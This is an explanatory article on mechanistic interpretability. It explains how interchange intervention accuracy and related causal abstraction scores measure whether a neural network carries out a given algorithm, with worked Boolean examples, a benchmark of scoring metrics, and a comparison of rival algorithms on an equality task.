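# Scoring how well an algorithm describes a neural network: interchange intervention accuracy and near-ties between rival algorithms

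## What does it mean to say that a network carries out an algorithm, and why is the answer a matter of degree?

A training procedure adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes down the steps that lead from input to output. Anyone who has the weights can follow every multiplication, but that doesn't settle what most people want to know, such as whether a network that judges sentences works out how two words relate before it takes account of a "not".

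Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the steps of a neural network's computation in terms a person can follow. The description is often an algorithm, meaning a short procedure with named intermediate results. To test one, researchers copy an internal state from one run of the network into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. The match is rarely perfect, so they score it by degree. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Several different algorithms may score almost the same on one network, and such near-ties need careful interpretation.

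Before modern neural networks, philosophers of mind were already asking what it takes for a brain, or any physical system, to carry out a computation. An early answer required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states that made their transitions match. Hilary Putnam and John Searle later objected that, with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, almost any system would count as carrying out almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) review this debate in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* and propose a stricter, causal criterion. The system must also respond to interference as the computation would, so that changing an intermediate result has corresponding effects in both.

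### One task, two algorithms

Take a network that receives three true-or-false features, o1, o2 and o3 (1 for true, 0 for false), and outputs

y = (o1 AND o2) OR o3.

A door opens when somebody enters a code and shows a card, or when a guard presses a button. There is more than one way to compute this rule.

- Algorithm A computes a = o1 AND o2, then y = a OR o3.
- Algorithm B computes b = o1 OR o3 and c = o2 OR o3, then y = b AND c.

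By the distributive law of logic, A and B give the same output on all eight possible inputs, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) makes the same distinction in general terms, treating a task as a function from inputs to outputs and each hypothesis about how to solve it as a separate algorithm.

A and B are still different algorithms, as two small hand-built networks show. Suppose each unit outputs 1 when the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In the first network, which carries out A, a hidden unit adds o1 and o2 with threshold 2, and the output unit adds that result to o3 with threshold 1. In the second, which carries out B, one hidden unit adds o1 and o3 with threshold 1, another adds o2 and o3 with threshold 1, and the output unit outputs 1 only if both hidden units do. The units of a trained network aren't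 labeled with the steps they compute, and they rarely match the steps of an algorithm so neatly.

### Swapping an internal state

We can write both the algorithms and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule that computes each one from others. This lets us force a variable to some value, ignoring its usual rule, and work out how the variables that depend on it change. The variables in algorithm A are the three features, a, and y, and those in the network are its activations, the numbers that its units produce during a run.

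An alignment connects the two. It is the claim that a given part of the network plays the role of a given variable of the algorithm. Call the part P; it might be one unit or a group of units. To test the claim, a researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source, and performs an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on the source input and record the state of P.
2. Run the network on the base input, but put the recorded state in place of the one P would otherwise have.
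3. Do the same in the algorithm, with the variable that P supposedly plays.
4. Compare the two outputs.

The network produces the recorded state when it runs on some input, so the researcher does not need to know beforehand which activations stand for "a is true".

Let the base (o1, o2, o3) be (1, 0, 0) and the source be (1, 1, 0). Without any swap, both algorithms output 0 on the base.

| Claim about P | Value on the base | Value on the source | Output after the swap |
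|---|---|---|---|
| P plays a (algorithm A) | a = 0 | a = 1 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |
| P plays b (algorithm B) | b = 1 | b = 1 | 1 AND 0 = 0 |

If the network carries out A, the swap should change the output from 0 to 1. If it carries out B, the swap should leave the output at 0, because b is 1 on both inputs and c is still 0. The researcher then performs the swap in the network. An output of 1 is evidence for A, with P corresponding to a, and an output of 0 is evidence for B, with P corresponding to b.

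Eight inputs give 64 ordered pairs of base and source, but the two claims in the table imply different outputs on only 20 of them. For the hidden unit of the network built for A, the claim that it plays the role of a matches the network's output in all 64 swaps. The claim that it plays the role of b is false but still matches in 44.

Swapping takes more work than the common alternative, which is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a variable off the activations. A probe can show that information is present at a location, but the network may not use it there. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on a language network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Their probes found the variable at nearly every location they tried, but their swaps found only a few locations where it affected the output.

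### Exact causal abstraction

An algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of a network, under a given alignment, when the two agree under every matched intervention. For algorithm A, with u as the base and s as the source, the condition reads

A(u, with a set to its value on s) = N(u, with P set to its state on s), for all u and all s,

where N is the network. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues introduces the condition with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that some location holds the sum of the first two. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), a swap at that location should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis passes only if the corresponding equation holds for every pair of inputs.

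The number of tests grows with the number of variables. Algorithm A needs 64 swaps. Algorithm B needs 64 for b, 64 for c, and another 512 in which b and c take their values from two different sources at once. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) count swaps this way for a task with four positions and three possible shapes in each. The task has only 81 inputs, but it has 81 × 81 × 81 swaps with two sources, or more than half a million. Their network, which they had built by hand to fit the algorithm, passed.

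An algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network only if every swap matches. If 63 of the 64 swaps for algorithm A match, A fails this test just as it would if none matched.

### From exact tests to a graded score

This strictness was a problem for trained networks from the start. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the term "interchange intervention" in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They studied BERT, a language model from Google, on a task about negation. For example, "dance" implies "move", but "not move" implies "not dance". Their algorithm first finds the relation between the two words that differ, then reverses it if the sentence contains "not". They chose one of 36 candidate locations in BERT and swapped its state between every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps.

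The paper could report agreement only within subsets of the data. A greedy search found four groups, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, in which every swap had the result the algorithm implied. This is very unlikely to be luck, because if the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would have been below one in a hundred million. But the largest group covers less than 4% of the data. The paper acknowledges that searching better or testing a different location might have revealed a larger one, and that the method was "not yet formally grounded".

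The 2021 paper took its definition of abstraction from existing work on causality and set out the procedure that researchers still follow, in which they propose an algorithm, search for an alignment, and test it with swaps. It then applied the exact condition to a version of BERT that answered 88% of the test questions correctly on a harder set of logical inferences. The authors did not expect a perfect match, because training is approximate and varies from run to run, and even their best network made mistakes on the task. So they again measured the largest subset on which the condition held. From 1,000 examples they formed a million ordered pairs, linked two examples whenever the swaps in both directions matched, and looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other.

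Under this measure, a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same group, even if each of them matches with all the rest. A network whose failures are rare but scattered can therefore look much worse than it is. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced the size of the group with the share of swaps that succeed, which they named interchange intervention accuracy.

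The same paper contains a tiny network that shows why good behaviour does not bring an exact match with it. The task is x1 AND x2. The algorithm stores each input in a variable of its own and then combines the two. The network has two hidden units:

h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2

h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2

and it outputs "true" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1. On the four possible inputs it makes no mistakes. When both inputs are true, the sum is 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05.

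If we take h1 from the source (1, 0), where it is 0.45, and put it into a run on the base (0, 1), where h2 is 0.5, the algorithm combines a true x1 with a true x2 and gives "true". The network's sum is 0.95, so it gives "false". Each hidden unit carries a small contribution from the other unit's input. In an ordinary run on two true inputs, those contributions lift the sum above 1, but the swap removes them. Of the 32 swaps across both hidden units, 6 fail, so the accuracy is 81.25%. Ordinary training did not correct this because no ordinary input produces that combination of states. After a single training step on a swap of this kind, the network matched the algorithm on all 32.

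Geiger and colleagues reported in 2022 that they "rarely" saw a perfect score in larger networks. They take a higher score to mean that one can more safely reason about the algorithm in place of the network. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't specify how high the score must be.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, defined approximate abstraction for causal models in general before anyone applied it to neural networks. They measured how far an abstraction is from exact by the largest discrepancy that any intervention produces. IIA is an average, so a few bad failures among many successes barely change it.

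Another option is to keep the exact standard and change the algorithm, which Geiger and colleagues consider in their 2025 paper. For example, a network might compare pairs of objects correctly except that it treats one particular unequal pair as equal. A simple comparison algorithm nearly fits this network, and a version that includes the exception fits it perfectly. By the strict definition, the network carries out the version with the exception. Yet the simple algorithm may predict more about new cases, and only the simple algorithm lets us say that the network is wrong about that pair. With enough exceptions, some algorithm will fit any network exactly, but it will be no easier to understand than the network itself. A graded score lets researchers keep the readable algorithm and count its failures.

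### The algorithm, the alignment and the tests

The resulting number depends on the alignment and the set of tests as well as the algorithm. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the method to the language model Alpaca, states in its definition that an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network only "relative to a particular alignment".

The worked swap shows how much the alignment matters. When P was aligned with b, algorithm B implied an output of 0, while algorithm A implied 1. Suppose P is aligned with c in algorithm B instead. The source (1, 1, 0) gives c = 1 and the base (1, 0, 0) gives b = 1, so after the swap B also outputs 1. This pair of inputs no longer distinguishes A from B, although the network and both algorithms are unchanged.

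A low score is ambiguous. The network may not use A at all, or it may use A but hold the variable a somewhere other than P. Checking every possible location is infeasible in a network of any size. Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the method, written by its developers, calls the set of possible alignments "astronomically large". The variable may also be spread across many units, so that no group of units corresponds to it. *Parasite Features* (2026) explains that the term "causal abstraction" covers several definitions of equivalence. Some of them allow for spread-out variables by first passing the activations through a learned, invertible transformation called the alignment map.

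The choice of tests is easier to overlook. Nobody can test a language model on every pair of inputs, so researchers choose which inputs to sample from. The 2021 study, for example, used only inputs that the network already answered correctly. Geiger and colleagues' general definition of approximate abstraction explicitly includes the probability distribution over interventions, along with the similarity measure and the statistic that summarizes it. In the network built for A, the false claim that the hidden unit plays the role of b matches in 44 of 64 swaps, or 69%. That claim would score 100%, the same as the true one, if the tests were drawn only from those 44 pairs, and zero if they were drawn only from the other 20.

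## How is the fit scored, and what do the different scores measure?

A score for the fit between an algorithm and a network condenses many comparisons into one number. In their general theory of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues show that anyone who builds such a score has to choose:

- a similarity function, which compares the outcome in the algorithm with the outcome in the network for a single intervention
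- an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of drawing each intervention
- a statistic, such as the mean or the minimum, which turns all the similarities into one number.

To compute the score, a researcher samples as many interventions as the budget allows and runs each one in both the network and the algorithm. The researcher then translates the network's final state into the algorithm's terms and compares the outcomes.

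Some interventions on the network have no counterpart in the algorithm, and the test excludes them. For example, if a variable corresponds to a pair of units, setting only one of the units may not give the variable a definite value.

Some researchers use a distance instead of a similarity, so a lower number means a better fit. Readers who compare papers need to check which one each paper uses.

### The formula for interchange intervention accuracy

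IIA is the case in which the similarity is 1 if the two outputs are identical and 0 if they differ, and the statistic is the mean. For an algorithm H and a network N, the formula that Geiger and colleagues give amounts to

IIA(H, N) = E_{i ~ Q} [ 1( out(τ(N_i)) = out(H_{ω(i)}) ) ]

where:

- i is one interchange intervention on the network, which fixes the base input and sets the chosen part P to its state on the source input
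- Q is the intervention distribution, and i ~ Q means that we draw i at random from it
- N_i is the complete state of the network under that intervention
- τ translates a state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables
- ω translates the intervention, so that ω(i) gives the algorithm the same base input and sets the matching variable to its value on the same source input
- H_{ω(i)} is the complete state of the algorithm under the translated intervention
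- out keeps the output variables and discards all the others
- 1( ) equals 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 if it is false
- E is the expected value, or long-run average.

The alignment doesn't appear as a separate symbol on the right-hand side because it determines both τ and ω.

If Q gives every pair of inputs the same probability, the expected value is a simple proportion. For algorithm A in the running task it is

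IIA = (1/64) × Σ_u Σ_s 1( N(u, P set to its state on s) = A(u, a set to its value on s) ),

with u running over the eight base inputs and s over the eight source inputs.

In eight of the 64 pairs, the base and the source are the same input, so swapping P's state changes nothing. As Geiger and colleagues point out, a score that used only such pairs would measure how often the network and the algorithm give the same output. Any algorithm that matches the network's outputs will therefore match it on these eight pairs, regardless of the algorithm's intermediate steps.

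### All 64 pairs in the running task

Take the hand-built network that carries out A, in which the hidden unit P computes o1 AND o2. After a swap, the network's output is

(a on the source) OR (o3 on the base).

Algorithm A implies exactly this output if P plays a, so all 64 pairs match and A scores 100%.

Now test algorithm B with the same swaps, under the claim that P plays b. Algorithm B implies the output

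(b on the source) AND (c on the base),

where b = o1 OR o3 and c = o2 OR o3. Of the eight possible sources, two make a true and six make b true. How often the two predictions differ depends on the base:

| Base inputs | Network's output after the swap | Output implied by "P plays b" | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 = 1 (four inputs) | 1 | b on the source | 8 of 32 |
| o3 = 0, o2 = 1 (two inputs) | a on the source | b on the source | 8 of 16 |
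| o3 = 0, o2 = 0 (two inputs) | a on the source | 0 | 4 of 16 |

The two rivals therefore predict different outputs after the swap on 20 pairs, called discriminating pairs. Their predictions match on the other 44, so B scores 44/64, or 68.75%. Without the eight pairs in which base and source are the same, B would score 36/56, or about 64%.

We can also reject the claim about b without looking at any outputs. The sources (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) both leave P at 0, but b is false on the first and true on the second, so we cannot determine b from the state of P. Geiger and colleagues note this possibility when they explain how to construct an alignment from swaps. If two inputs produce the same internal state but different values of the variable, the exact relation doesn't hold.

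An alignment that makes no sense can still get a respectable IIA score, because the calculation takes the value of b from the source input and never reads it from the network.

### Average against worst case

If we keep the same swaps and similarity function but replace the mean with the minimum, A still scores 100%, but B scores zero because at least one of its predictions is wrong.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* scores fit by the worst case. It calls an abstraction approximate to degree α if no permitted intervention, under any background conditions, produces a distance greater than α. This guarantees that the simple model's predictions of the effects of permitted interventions are never off by more than α.

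For true-or-false outputs, the worst-case distance adds nothing to the exact test, because each distance is either 0 or 1. It adds information only when outputs can be wrong by different amounts.

The worst-case error is also hard to measure. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 swaps from the millions possible on a language model, and all of them match. The average accuracy over all possible swaps must then be close to 100%, but the worst case is still unknown because a swap outside the sample could fail. The largest error in a sample only shows that the true worst case is at least that bad.

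The same paper offers a compromise for cases where some conditions are more probable than others. It averages the distance over the background conditions and takes the worst case only over the interventions. In the running task, the base input can serve as the background condition and the choice of source as the intervention. For the claim that P plays b, the share of the eight bases on which the swap fails is:

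| Source inputs | a | b | Failures across the eight bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0), (0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| (1,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 25% |

The worst sources fail on half the bases, so B scores 50% under this rule. With the same network, algorithm, alignment and swaps, B scores 68.75%, 50% or 0% depending on the statistic.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* softens the worst case further by weighting each low-level version of an intervention by its probability. A high-level intervention such as "set the room to 70°F" can happen in many ways at the level of molecules. One of them superheats a corner of the room and freezes the rest so that the mean is still 70°F. Nobody who adjusts a thermostat has this in mind, and a heater with a fan will almost never produce it, so it gets little weight. Interchange interventions impose a similar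 restriction, because they only use internal states that the network produces on some real input.

The better statistic depends on what the score is for. An average suits a researcher who wants to know how much of a network's behavior an algorithm accounts for, but it suits someone who plans to rely on the algorithm in every case, including rare ones, less well.

### Exact match against graded distance

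IIA counts every wrong output as equally wrong. The two-unit network for x1 AND x2 failed 6 of its 32 swaps because the sum of its hidden units did not exceed 1. The sum was 0.95 in two of the failures and exactly 1 in the other four, so all six would have counted as matches if the threshold had been slightly lower. A network that failed the same six swaps with sums far below 1 would have had the same IIA.

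A graded distance records the size of the error. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a detailed model that adds any two whole numbers and a simple model that adds only multiples of ten. The translation rounds each number down to a multiple of ten. Take 17 + 25:

1. The detailed model gives 42, which rounds down to 40.
2. The simple model receives 10 and 20, and gives 30.
3. The distance is 10.

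The two results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations. The average distance is therefore 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, the figure that Geiger and colleagues give. For the same pair of models, an exact-match score would be 55%, and the worst-case distance would be 10.

None of these scores can replace the others. A model that is wrong by 4 or 5 every time could also have an average distance of 4.5, but it would score 0% on exact match. A model that scores 55% on exact match could have errors in the thousands. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* also defines an intermediate score, the probability that the error is at least some chosen size β. In the adding example, this probability is 45% for β = 5 and zero for β = 11, because no error reaches 11.

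If the outcome has several variables, a graded distance requires a choice about how much weight to give each one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* gives the example of two researchers with the same data, one who doesn't care about errors in predicted gender and one who doesn't care about errors in predicted height. Each gives that variable zero weight, so they may judge the same model differently. In these terms, IIA gives all the weight to the output and none to the intermediate steps.

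The level at which distance is measured also matters because, according to the same paper, distances between low-level states may be unrelated to distances between the corresponding high-level states. Two sets of activations can be almost identical yet fall on opposite sides of a threshold, or be far apart yet lead to the same output. Close agreement between activations is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm's predictions will hold.

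Exact match is often reasonable for a classifier, because people act on the label. A graded distance, such as the difference between the probabilities that the network assigns to "true", is more useful for checking whether failures are near misses.

### When errors cancel

Failed swaps cannot cancel each other in IIA, because each failure contributes 0 and each success contributes 1. Many easy successes can shrink a failure's effect on the score but cannot remove it. Errors cannot cancel in an average of distances either, because a distance is never negative.

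Averaging the outputs before comparing them can cancel out errors. In the running task, the network outputs 1 on 40 of the 64 swaps (62.5%), and the claim that P plays b predicts 1 on 36 of them (56.25%), a gap of about 6 percentage points. But the predictions are wrong on 20 swaps. The network outputs 1 where B implies 0 on 12 of these, and 0 where B implies 1 on the other 8, so most of the errors cancel when only the rates are compared.

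Signed errors have the same problem. If the translation in the adding example rounds to the nearest ten, with a final 5 going up, the detailed model's result is 10 higher than the simple model's in 10% of cases and 10 lower in 15%. The average distance is 2.5, but the average signed error is only −0.5.

It's easy to confuse the two kinds of average when describing a score in writing. The formula in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* takes the expected distance between outcomes, so differences can't cancel out, but the caption to its climate illustration describes the distance between two expectations, where they can. Anyone who reuses such a score should check which one the code computes.

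Comparing distributions may be the only option for systems that are themselves random. If two simulations draw different random numbers, a mismatch in a single run means little, so the researcher can only check whether each outcome is equally common in both over many runs. This is a weaker form of agreement than matching run by run.

Errors can also cancel inside a single run. An algorithm may describe an intermediate step wrongly and then make a second mistake that corrects the first, so its output is right after every swap. If the similarity function compares only outputs, no statistic will reveal this.

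### A benchmark for the scores themselves

To test which scores distinguish right explanations from wrong ones, researchers need systems whose correct explanation is already known. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They include a gas of simulated particles described by the ideal gas law, a population of predators and prey described by equations, and the MOS 6502 processor described at several levels from transistors to instructions. The only neural network is a small transformer that ranks the numbers in a list. Its algorithm is known because a compiler called Tracr translated a short program directly into its weights, without any training.

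For each system, the team wrote a correct high-level explanation and the translation connecting it to the low-level simulation. They then broke the match on purpose. In the processor, for instance, they fixed one bit of a register at 0. In the transformer's explanation, they reversed the comparison so the ranks came out backwards.

They tested more than thirty metrics, counting a metric as successful if it gave correct explanations an error of at most 0.10 and broken ones an error of at least 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the metrics compare outputs on ordinary inputs, some compare how outputs respond when inputs change, and some, such as probes, measure what information the internal states contain. None of these reliably separated correct explanations from broken ones. The metrics based on causal abstraction, including IIA, did best, but they did not all succeed on the same cases.

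### The Causal Abstraction Error

The metric that Méloux and colleagues propose is the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). It follows the general recipe, with an average of distances as its statistic. For one intervention, the error is

D( outcome in the explanation, translated outcome in the system ),

where D is a measure of difference such as the squared error. The CAE is the mean of this quantity over many interventions, so 0 is a perfect result. Each intervention may set several variables at once.

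There are two ways to draw the interventions. In the top-down version, one picks variables of the explanation and values for them, then picks a low-level state that the translation maps to those values. In the bottom-up version, one picks a low-level state and uses the translation to find the matching values in the explanation. An explanation with zero error in one version has zero error in the other, but the two versions can give different errors for an imperfect explanation.

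Suppose a unit can take the levels 0, 1 and 2, and only level 2 counts as "true". Top-down sampling that picks "true" and "false" equally often sets the unit to level 2 half the time, while bottom-up sampling that picks each level equally often sets it to level 2 a third of the time. An explanation that is wrong mainly when the variable is true will therefore have a higher error under top-down sampling. Méloux and colleagues found such differences in a network of fruit-fly genes. Top-down sampling gave the higher error when they reversed the rule in the explanation. When they added noise to the outputs, bottom-up sampling gave higher errors even for the correct explanation, because it drew more states close to a boundary where a little noise changes the translated value.

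A simplified top-down calculation shows how the CAE differs from IIA in the running task. P = 1 means "b is true", P = 0 means "b is false", and the two are equally likely. The claim fails on four of the eight bases when b is false and on two when b is true, so the error is the average of 50% and 25%, or 37.5%. IIA implied a lower error for the same claim, 31.25%, because six of the eight source inputs make b true, so the swaps test that easier case three times as often as the other.

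The CAE also tests the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. An explanation of a network usually covers only a few units and treats the rest as irrelevant, which could be wrong. To check this, the researcher overwrites the unmapped parts with random values and leaves the explanation unchanged. If the output shifts, the error goes up.

Adding a spare hidden unit q to the network built for A shows why this could matter. The unit outputs 1 only if the three inputs sum to at least 4, which never happens, and the output unit adds q to its other inputs. All 64 swaps still match, so A scores 100% under IIA. But forcing q to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1 on the three input combinations where it should be 0. Whether this is a fault in the explanation depends on what the explanation is for. If it only needs to cover how the network handles its eight input combinations, q is harmless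 and the test is too strict. But someone who plans to edit the network, or suspects it will receive other inputs, would want to know about q.

Researchers can explain a network in stages, first by a detailed algorithm and then by a simpler one. Méloux and colleagues prove that the simple algorithm's error in describing the network is at most the sum of the errors at each stage. If the detailed algorithm describes the network with an error of 0.04, and the simple algorithm describes the detailed one with an error of 0.03, then the simple algorithm describes the network with an error of at most 0.07. The proof requires that the interventions at the different levels correspond, and that D is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

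### The six controlled failures

Alongside the ten systems, the team built six small cases, each with a valid and an invalid version that are hard to tell apart by observation. They computed each metric 100 times on both versions and tested whether the two sets of scores differed significantly.

| Invalid version | IIA | CAE without the test of unmapped parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden confounder: an unmapped food resource changes the final number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
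| 2. Backup path: two unmapped variables can switch the output on | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 3. Wrong intermediate variable: the system computes m = 2x, the explanation has m = 3x | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| 4. Spurious mediator: x sets m and y separately, but in the explanation m causes y | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| 5. Unreachable states: the explanation is wrong only for a value of m that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
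| 6. Wrong causal direction: m causes y, but in the explanation x sets y directly | Missed | Detected | Detected |

IIA misses the faults in cases 1 and 2 because it swaps only the parts that the alignment maps, and the faults are in other parts. The CAE also misses both cases without its test of unmapped parts. For the hidden confounder, adding that test raises its error from near zero to nearly one.

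In case 3, errors cancel inside a run. The system computes m = 2x and z = m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. If the source has x = s, the swap sets m to 2s in the system and 3s in the explanation, and both output 2s + 3. The outputs agree for every base and source, so IIA, which compares only outputs, is 100%. The CAE instead uses the same value of m in both. With m = 6, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

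This miss matters only if the explanation's claim includes the numbers themselves. Under the construction that Geiger and colleagues use, an internal state gets its meaning from the value that the algorithm's variable has on the same input. The system's 2x therefore stands for the explanation's 3x, much as a length in inches can stand for one in centimeters. The same applies to true-or-false variables, so an algorithm that stores "not a" and reverses it in the next step would also score 100% on the network built for A.

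The results for cases 4 and 6 are harder to reconcile with the definition. In case 4, swapping m leaves the system's output at its base value, while the explanation implies the source value. IIA should detect this mismatch, and it did. In case 6, the swap changes the system's output to the source value, while the explanation implies that it stays at the base value. By the formula, this mismatch should be just as easy to detect, but IIA missed it, probably because of how the benchmark chose its swaps. For example, if the benchmark swapped only the variables that the explanation treats as causes of the output, it would never have swapped m.

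The success in case 5 is also surprising. The explanation is wrong only at m = 1, but the system produces only m = 0 and m = 2, so swapping values between ordinary runs could never set m to 1. The noise that the benchmark adds to every variable, or some other feature of the implementation, may have produced the extra state. The count of two successes out of six therefore describes one implementation of IIA, and another might do better or worse on these two cases.

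### How far the benchmark reaches

The CAE detected most of the faults with about 30 interventions, although the gas simulation needed more, as do errors that only show up on rare inputs. In case 5, the test of unmapped parts sometimes pushed the valid system into the problematic region as well, which raised the error of the correct explanation and made the two versions harder to tell apart.

There is also less evidence for that test than the count of ten systems suggests, because most of them have no unmapped parts to disturb. An appendix of the paper lists two exceptions, the gene network and a logic circuit, but the logic circuit is described as having no unmapped parts either. The evidence for testing unmapped parts therefore comes largely from the first two controlled failures, which the team designed to require the test.

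Méloux and colleagues acknowledge several limits. All their high-level explanations are deterministic. Other people might have chosen different systems or broken them differently, and they suggest outside contributions and blind evaluations. They also state that the CAE evaluates an explanation together with a given translation, so a poor explanation can pass if the translation is complicated enough. A consistency score also does not measure whether an explanation is simple enough, or at the right level, to be a good one.

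Top-down sampling is also difficult to use on trained networks. It has to find a low-level state that means "a is true", which requires knowing which states stand for which values. In the benchmark, the team knew this because they wrote every translation by hand, but researchers who study a trained network usually don't have such a translation. They can still compute IIA, which doesn't need one.

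## What happened when researchers scored rival algorithms on the same network?

Nobody knows beforehand which algorithm a trained network carries out, so a single IIA score is hard to judge. A score of 85% is impressive if every other plausible algorithm gets 50%, but much less so if another one gets 84%. Some researchers have therefore scored several algorithms for one task on the same network.

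### Hierarchical equality

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, used a task that psychologists give to people and animals to test relational reasoning. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is

(w = x) = (y = z).

The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, but (A, B, C, C) is false. The team represented each object as a list of random numbers and trained small three-layer networks. The networks answered every test question correctly, including those about objects that were not in the training data.

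The three rival algorithms all solve the task perfectly:

- Both equalities: work out whether w = x and whether y = z, then compare the two results.
- Left equality: work out only whether w = x, and leave everything else to the last step.
- First object: store only which object w is, and leave everything else to the last step.

Geiger and colleagues looked for these variables with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that they introduced in the same paper. DAS is meant for variables that do not sit in any one group of units. They illustrate the problem with a network for x1 AND x2 that has two hidden units:

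h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The network outputs "true" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only if both inputs are true. On the source input (1, 1), h1 is 0.60, and on the base input (0, 1), h2 is 0.94. If h1 represents x1, copying h1's source value into the base run should give "true", because x1 is true on the source and x2 is true on the base. But the sum is then only 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

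The two hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating (h1, h2) back gives x1 and x2. We can then replace x1 with its value on the source input, rotate forward again, and run the rest of the network. The sum is now 1.88 and the output is "true".

DAS finds a suitable rotation by gradient descent. It performs many swaps and repeatedly adjusts the rotation to bring the network's outputs closer to those the algorithm implies, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses which layer to search and how many rotated coordinates to swap for each variable.

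The table gives the resulting IIA, in percent, for a network with 16 units per layer and another with 32.

| Units per layer | Coordinates per variable | Layer 1: both equalities | Layer 1: left equality | Layer 1: first object | Layer 2: both equalities | Layer 2: left equality | Layer 2: first object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 88 | 85 | 51 | 51 | 54 | 52 |
| 16 | 2 | 97 | 85 | 50 | 54 | 55 | 52 |
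| 16 | 8 | 100 | 90 | 52 | 57 | 56 | 53 |
| 32 | 2 | 93 | 92 | 52 | 63 | 65 | 55 |
| 32 | 4 | 97 | 94 | 51 | 63 | 65 | 55 |
| 32 | 16 | 99 | 99 | 49 | 67 | 65 | 55 |

In layer 1, the first-object algorithm scored at least 34 points below each of the others. The gap between "both equalities" and "left equality" was only 0 to 12 points, depending on the network and the number of coordinates. In layer 2, "left equality" was slightly ahead in four of the six rows, and in layer 3 every algorithm scored between 49% and 53%. Someone who searched only layer 2 would have no reason to prefer "both equalities". By that layer, the network has probably begun to combine the two equalities into its final answer, so neither can be swapped on its own.

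Geiger and colleagues concluded from the best alignment for each algorithm that the network stores both equalities and "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". In an appendix, they add that when IIA is below 100%, the ranking of the algorithms still shows which one approximates the network better.

### Which swaps could tell the three apart?

The paper doesn't report separate results on discriminating pairs, but we can work out which pairs these are. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C), for which the answer is false, and the source is (D, D, E, F). Under "left equality", the swap changes nothing because the left pair matches in both inputs, so the output should stay false. Under "first object", the swap turns the base into (D, A, B, C), where neither pair matches, so the output should become true.

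These two algorithms disagree whenever the left pair of the source matches. If it matches in half the sources, a swap that transfers the left equality perfectly will agree with "first object" about half the time. A swap with no effect on the output would also score about 50% (the no-change baseline), because "first object" implies a change only when the left pair of the base matches. The scores of 49% to 52% in layer 1 are therefore no better than this baseline, and the wide gap is good evidence against the first-object algorithm in that layer.

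"Both equalities" and "left equality" have no discriminating pairs when we swap the variable they share, w = x. Both algorithms compare the swapped-in value with whether y = z on the base, so they always give the same output. "Both equalities" also requires the network to store the right equality, y = z, in a form we can swap, so if it fits a network exactly, "left equality" must too.

The table's row for 16 units and 8 coordinates per variable therefore looks odd, because "both equalities" scored 100% in layer 1 and "left equality" only 90%. The tests for "both equalities" included swaps of the left variable alone, so the same rotation and coordinates would have given "left equality" a score close to 100%. The search most likely failed to find the best rotation for "left equality". Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on where the search starts, so they ran each search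 three times and reported the best result.

The researchers don't report a margin of error or how much the three runs differed. The scores in the table are for the swaps that DAS trained on, although the appendix also tracks accuracy on unseen swaps. Each algorithm had its own set of 640,000 training swaps, so the rival algorithms were not scored on the same swaps.

The paper reports several baselines. One searches for the best block of neighboring units without any rotation. In layer 1, it gave 60% for "both equalities" and 64% for "left equality", which reverses the order. Another replaces the rotation that DAS learned with the closest one that keeps units separate, and it gave 73% and 60% respectively. The block-search figures may be wrong. The paper prints the same nine numbers for a different task on a different network, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.

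Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which perform the task at chance. DAS could raise IIA when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, but not when the layer was small. Later work examined the concern that a flexible search can find an alignment that training did not produce.

### Looking inside a variable that fits

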